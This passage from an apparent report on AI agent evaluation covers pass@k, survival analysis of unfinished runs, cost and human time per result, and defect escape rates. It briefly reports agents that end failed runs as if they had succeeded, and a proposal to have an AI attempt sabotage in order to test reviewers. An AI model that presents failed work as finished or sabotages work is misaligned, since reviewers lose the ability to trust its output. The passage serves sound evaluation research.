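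The results for GPT-6 Astra show how misleading the average can be. If it had a 58.3% chance of success on every task, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one success on practically every task, yet it had none on 147 of the 507. After 20 failures, an agent's success rate on a task could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, so the task may not be impossible for it. At $30 per attempt and check, an evaluator would have spent $600 on each of those 147 tasks and learned only that a correct result probably costs more than about $200.

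Researchers can detect repeated errors by plotting pass@k against k. If the curve levels off well below 100%, further attempts are mostly wasted.

### Counting runs that never finish

Some runs end without a correct result because the money or time runs out. If the program from MirrorCode's $2,600 run still failed some tests, for example, we know only that full correctness would have cost more than $2,600. Leaving out such runs makes an agent look cheaper than it is, and so does counting $2,600 as the cost of success.

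Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which treats each of these patients as an unfinished observation, known to have survived at least that long. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its run, and treats runs that reach the 20-step limit as unfinished. The method also works with spending in place of steps.

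Suppose an evaluator gives an agent up to $100 for each of ten tasks. It solves four, at costs of $10, $20, $40 and $80. A power cut stops two runs at $30, and the other four reach $100 unsolved. The usual estimate, the Kaplan-Meier curve, starts at 100% unsolved. At each success, it multiplies the unsolved share by the fraction of runs still going that did not succeed at that point:

9/10 × 8/9 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 53%.

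The third factor's denominator is 6 because the power cut has already removed two runs. The estimated share solved for $100 is therefore 47%. Counting the interrupted runs as failures would give 40%, and dropping them would give 50%.

The four successes cost $37.50 on average, but the evaluator spent $610 in all, or $152.50 per solved task. The median cost is above $100, but its exact value is unknown. An evaluator can report the average spending per task under the $100 limit, which is the area under the curve up to $100. Here it is about $72, and dividing by the 47% solved gives about $155 per solved task.

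This method assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how well it was going. That is true when a power cut ends the run, but not when the agent gives up because it is stuck. If the two runs had ended because the agent submitted a faulty program, as agents often do in ProgramBench, they should count as unsolved at every higher budget too, and the share solved would be 40%. Evaluators therefore need to record why each run ended.

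A curve showing the share of tasks solved at each budget avoids most of these difficulties and is easy to read. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) presents such curves for two agent programs, OpenClaw and NanoBot, using time and memory instead of money. Both ran the same small, old model, GPT-4o mini, on 23 tasks. Within ten seconds, NanoBot had fully completed three tasks and OpenClaw one. Each had completed five by 30 seconds and ended with six, so a single final score would have hidden NanoBot's early lead.

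The study also shows how failures can distort a comparison of time and memory use. Salman and colleagues counted one program as better on a task if it did at least as well with no more time or memory, and was strictly better on at least one of the three. An agent that gives up immediately would do very well by this rule, because it would use less time and memory than another program that also failed. NanoBot won on 18 of the 23 tasks, but on ten of those, both programs had failed and NanoBot had only used less time or memory.

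A $100 budget can also be spent on one long run or ten short ones. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines pass@(k, T), the probability of at least one success in k runs of at most T rounds each. Reporting it for several values of k and T shows whether an agent needs more attempts or longer ones.

### Human time and escaped defects

Dollar costs can hide how much people contribute, so a measure of autonomy should also report human time per accepted result:

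total human time on all attempts / number of accepted results.

The total includes time spent briefing the agent, monitoring it, and reviewing and correcting its work, even when nobody uses that work. Suppose an agent writes ten reports. Reviewers accept six after spending 30 minutes correcting each, and reject four after spending 20 minutes on each. The average is about 43 minutes per accepted report, but it would be 30 if the time spent on rejected reports were left out.

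METR's estimates of patch repair time cover only part of this total. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) records more of it, on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Its records for experts working with AI include setting up the task, prompting, waiting for output, monitoring, review and correction. The tasks come from OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this benchmark to analyse whether models under human oversight could be cheaper and faster than experts working without them.

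AI companies could collect similar data from their own researchers. Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks how much of a researcher's day goes to directing AI systems, reviewing their output and debugging it. They acknowledge that the software raises privacy concerns and can't measure mental effort, so it would record an exhausting hour of review the same way as an easy one.

Reviewers can reduce the human time per result simply by checking less carefully. The time figure therefore needs a second figure beside it, the rate at which defects escape review:

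defects found after acceptance / all defects found.

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some record and ended the conversation normally. A superficial reviewer who accepted every run with those two features would miss these failures, and at least 61% of the runs the reviewer accepted would be wrong.

The escape rate is the share of faulty results that pass review, but a user cares about the share of accepted results that are faulty. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faulty results and accepts every good one. If half of an agent's results are faulty, about 17% of the accepted ones will be faulty. If only 5% of its results are faulty, about 1% of the accepted ones will be. A report should give both the escape rate and the faulty share of accepted results.

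Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI R&D automation, including researcher headcount, the share of research spending that goes to computing power, the actions that AI systems may take without human approval, and defects in AI-generated work. To track defects, companies would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and records of how AI monitored training runs. For each item, they would record the kind of review it had, any defects and their severity, and whether someone found them during review, before production or afterwards. These metrics are proposals and have no results yet. Chan and colleagues expect the defect metric to take the most effort of the oversight metrics, and warn that companies may be reluctant to publish it because it could expose weak review.

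The metric also depends on finding the defects eventually. A company that never looks for errors after release would report an escape rate of zero. Recent work will look cleaner than old work because its defects have had less time to surface, so comparisons should cover the same length of time after release for each batch.

Evaluators can use two methods to estimate how many defects remain hidden. The first is to plant known defects and count how many the reviewers catch. Chan and colleagues suggest a version of this in which an AI system is told to attempt sabotage. The second is to have two people review the same work separately. If one finds 40 defects, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's defects. If that reviewer finds half of all defects, there are about 60, and both reviewers have missed about ten. The estimate is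 too low if both reviewers overlook the same kinds of error, as two copies of the same AI model probably would.

### Whether strict standards are practical

A common objection is cost, since showing 99% reliability takes about 300 successes in a row. That many runs would cost about $1.50 at the roughly half a cent per run in Khanal and colleagues' study, but $780,000 at $2,600 per run. Expense limits even modest repetition, and is why *IDA-Bench* (2025), a data analysis benchmark, reports pass^k for only two models. The results were still informative, with DeepSeek-V3 falling from 25% on one attempt to 5% on three.

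Showing that an agent falls short takes far fewer trials than showing that it meets the standard. An agent with a 90% success rate will fail once in the first ten runs on average, and a single failure ends a streak of 300. Only agents already close to the standard need hundreds of runs. Evaluators can also save money by choosing between more tasks and more runs per task according to what they want to measure. With one run per task, Astra's success rate in Li and colleagues' test would have had a standard error of about 2.2 points. Twenty runs per task reduced it only to 2.0, because most of the uncertainty came from which tasks were in the test. Adding tasks is therefore the better way to make the average more precise, but evaluators need repeated runs to measure how consistently an agent succeeds on the same task.

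Full-correctness scores also depend on the task requirements, which can contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Agents' success rates were much higher on the corrected set. Li and colleagues used a language model to play the customer, and an automated audit flagged 6% of the customer's follow-up messages for containing something the script didn't support, with rates from 0.4% to 24% depending on the model being tested. Human reviewers confirmed substantially fewer errors, so the true rate may be lower, but even a few such errors matter when the standard is 99%.

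How far a strict standard can be trusted therefore depends on how well evaluators audit it. They can publish the requirements before they see any results, have a second expert look for mistakes, and test professionals against the same standard. If competent professionals' work meets the standard only 68% of the time, as the original patches did in METR's study of maintainers, an agent's failure to reach 99% is weaker evidence that it isn't ready.

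Strict standards can also hide early progress. In Salman and colleagues' test, each program fully completed six tasks, but NanoBot made at least partial progress on ten and OpenClaw on only six. Reporting only full completions would show a tie. The partial scores may not be very informative here, though, because an earlier set of scores for the same 23 tasks differed from this one on ten of NanoBot's tasks and eight of OpenClaw's. Partial credit is useful for detecting progress below the standard, but it doesn't measure how far a program is from meeting it.

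Rabanser and colleagues answer the more basic objection that agents will become reliable as they become more capable. They grant that a perfect agent would be perfectly reliable, but point out that today's agents are far from perfect and that agents with equal success rates can fail in very different ways. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. An agent that suggests research ideas should produce different ones each time, and pass@k is the better measure for that kind of work when there is a good way to check the ideas.

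### What a benchmark report could show

No single number suits every use, so a benchmark report should put several side by side, each with the information needed to interpret it.

| Figure | What to report with it |
|---|---|
| Average partial credit | How the designer divided and weighted each task |
| Success rate at full correctness | Number of tasks and runs, errors found in the requirements, and the human success rate |
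| pass@k and pass^k for the same k | Number of tasks always solved and never solved, and whether the wording varied between runs |
| Share of tasks solved at each budget | Every unfinished run and the reason it ended |
| Cost per correct result | Separate amounts for attempts, checks and repairs |
| Human time per accepted result | Time spent on rejected results |
| Share of accepted results with defects, by severity | How long anyone looked for defects, and how many planted ones the review caught |

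Most benchmarks could fill in the first four rows from existing data or by running each task a few more times. The last three require people to keep records of their work, so they suit companies' internal trials better than public leaderboards.

Evaluators should also publish the result, cost and stopping point of every attempt, so others can recalculate the figures for a different budget or a more expensive check. Salman and colleagues couldn't explain why their two sets of scores didn't match, because the records didn't show which run produced which score.
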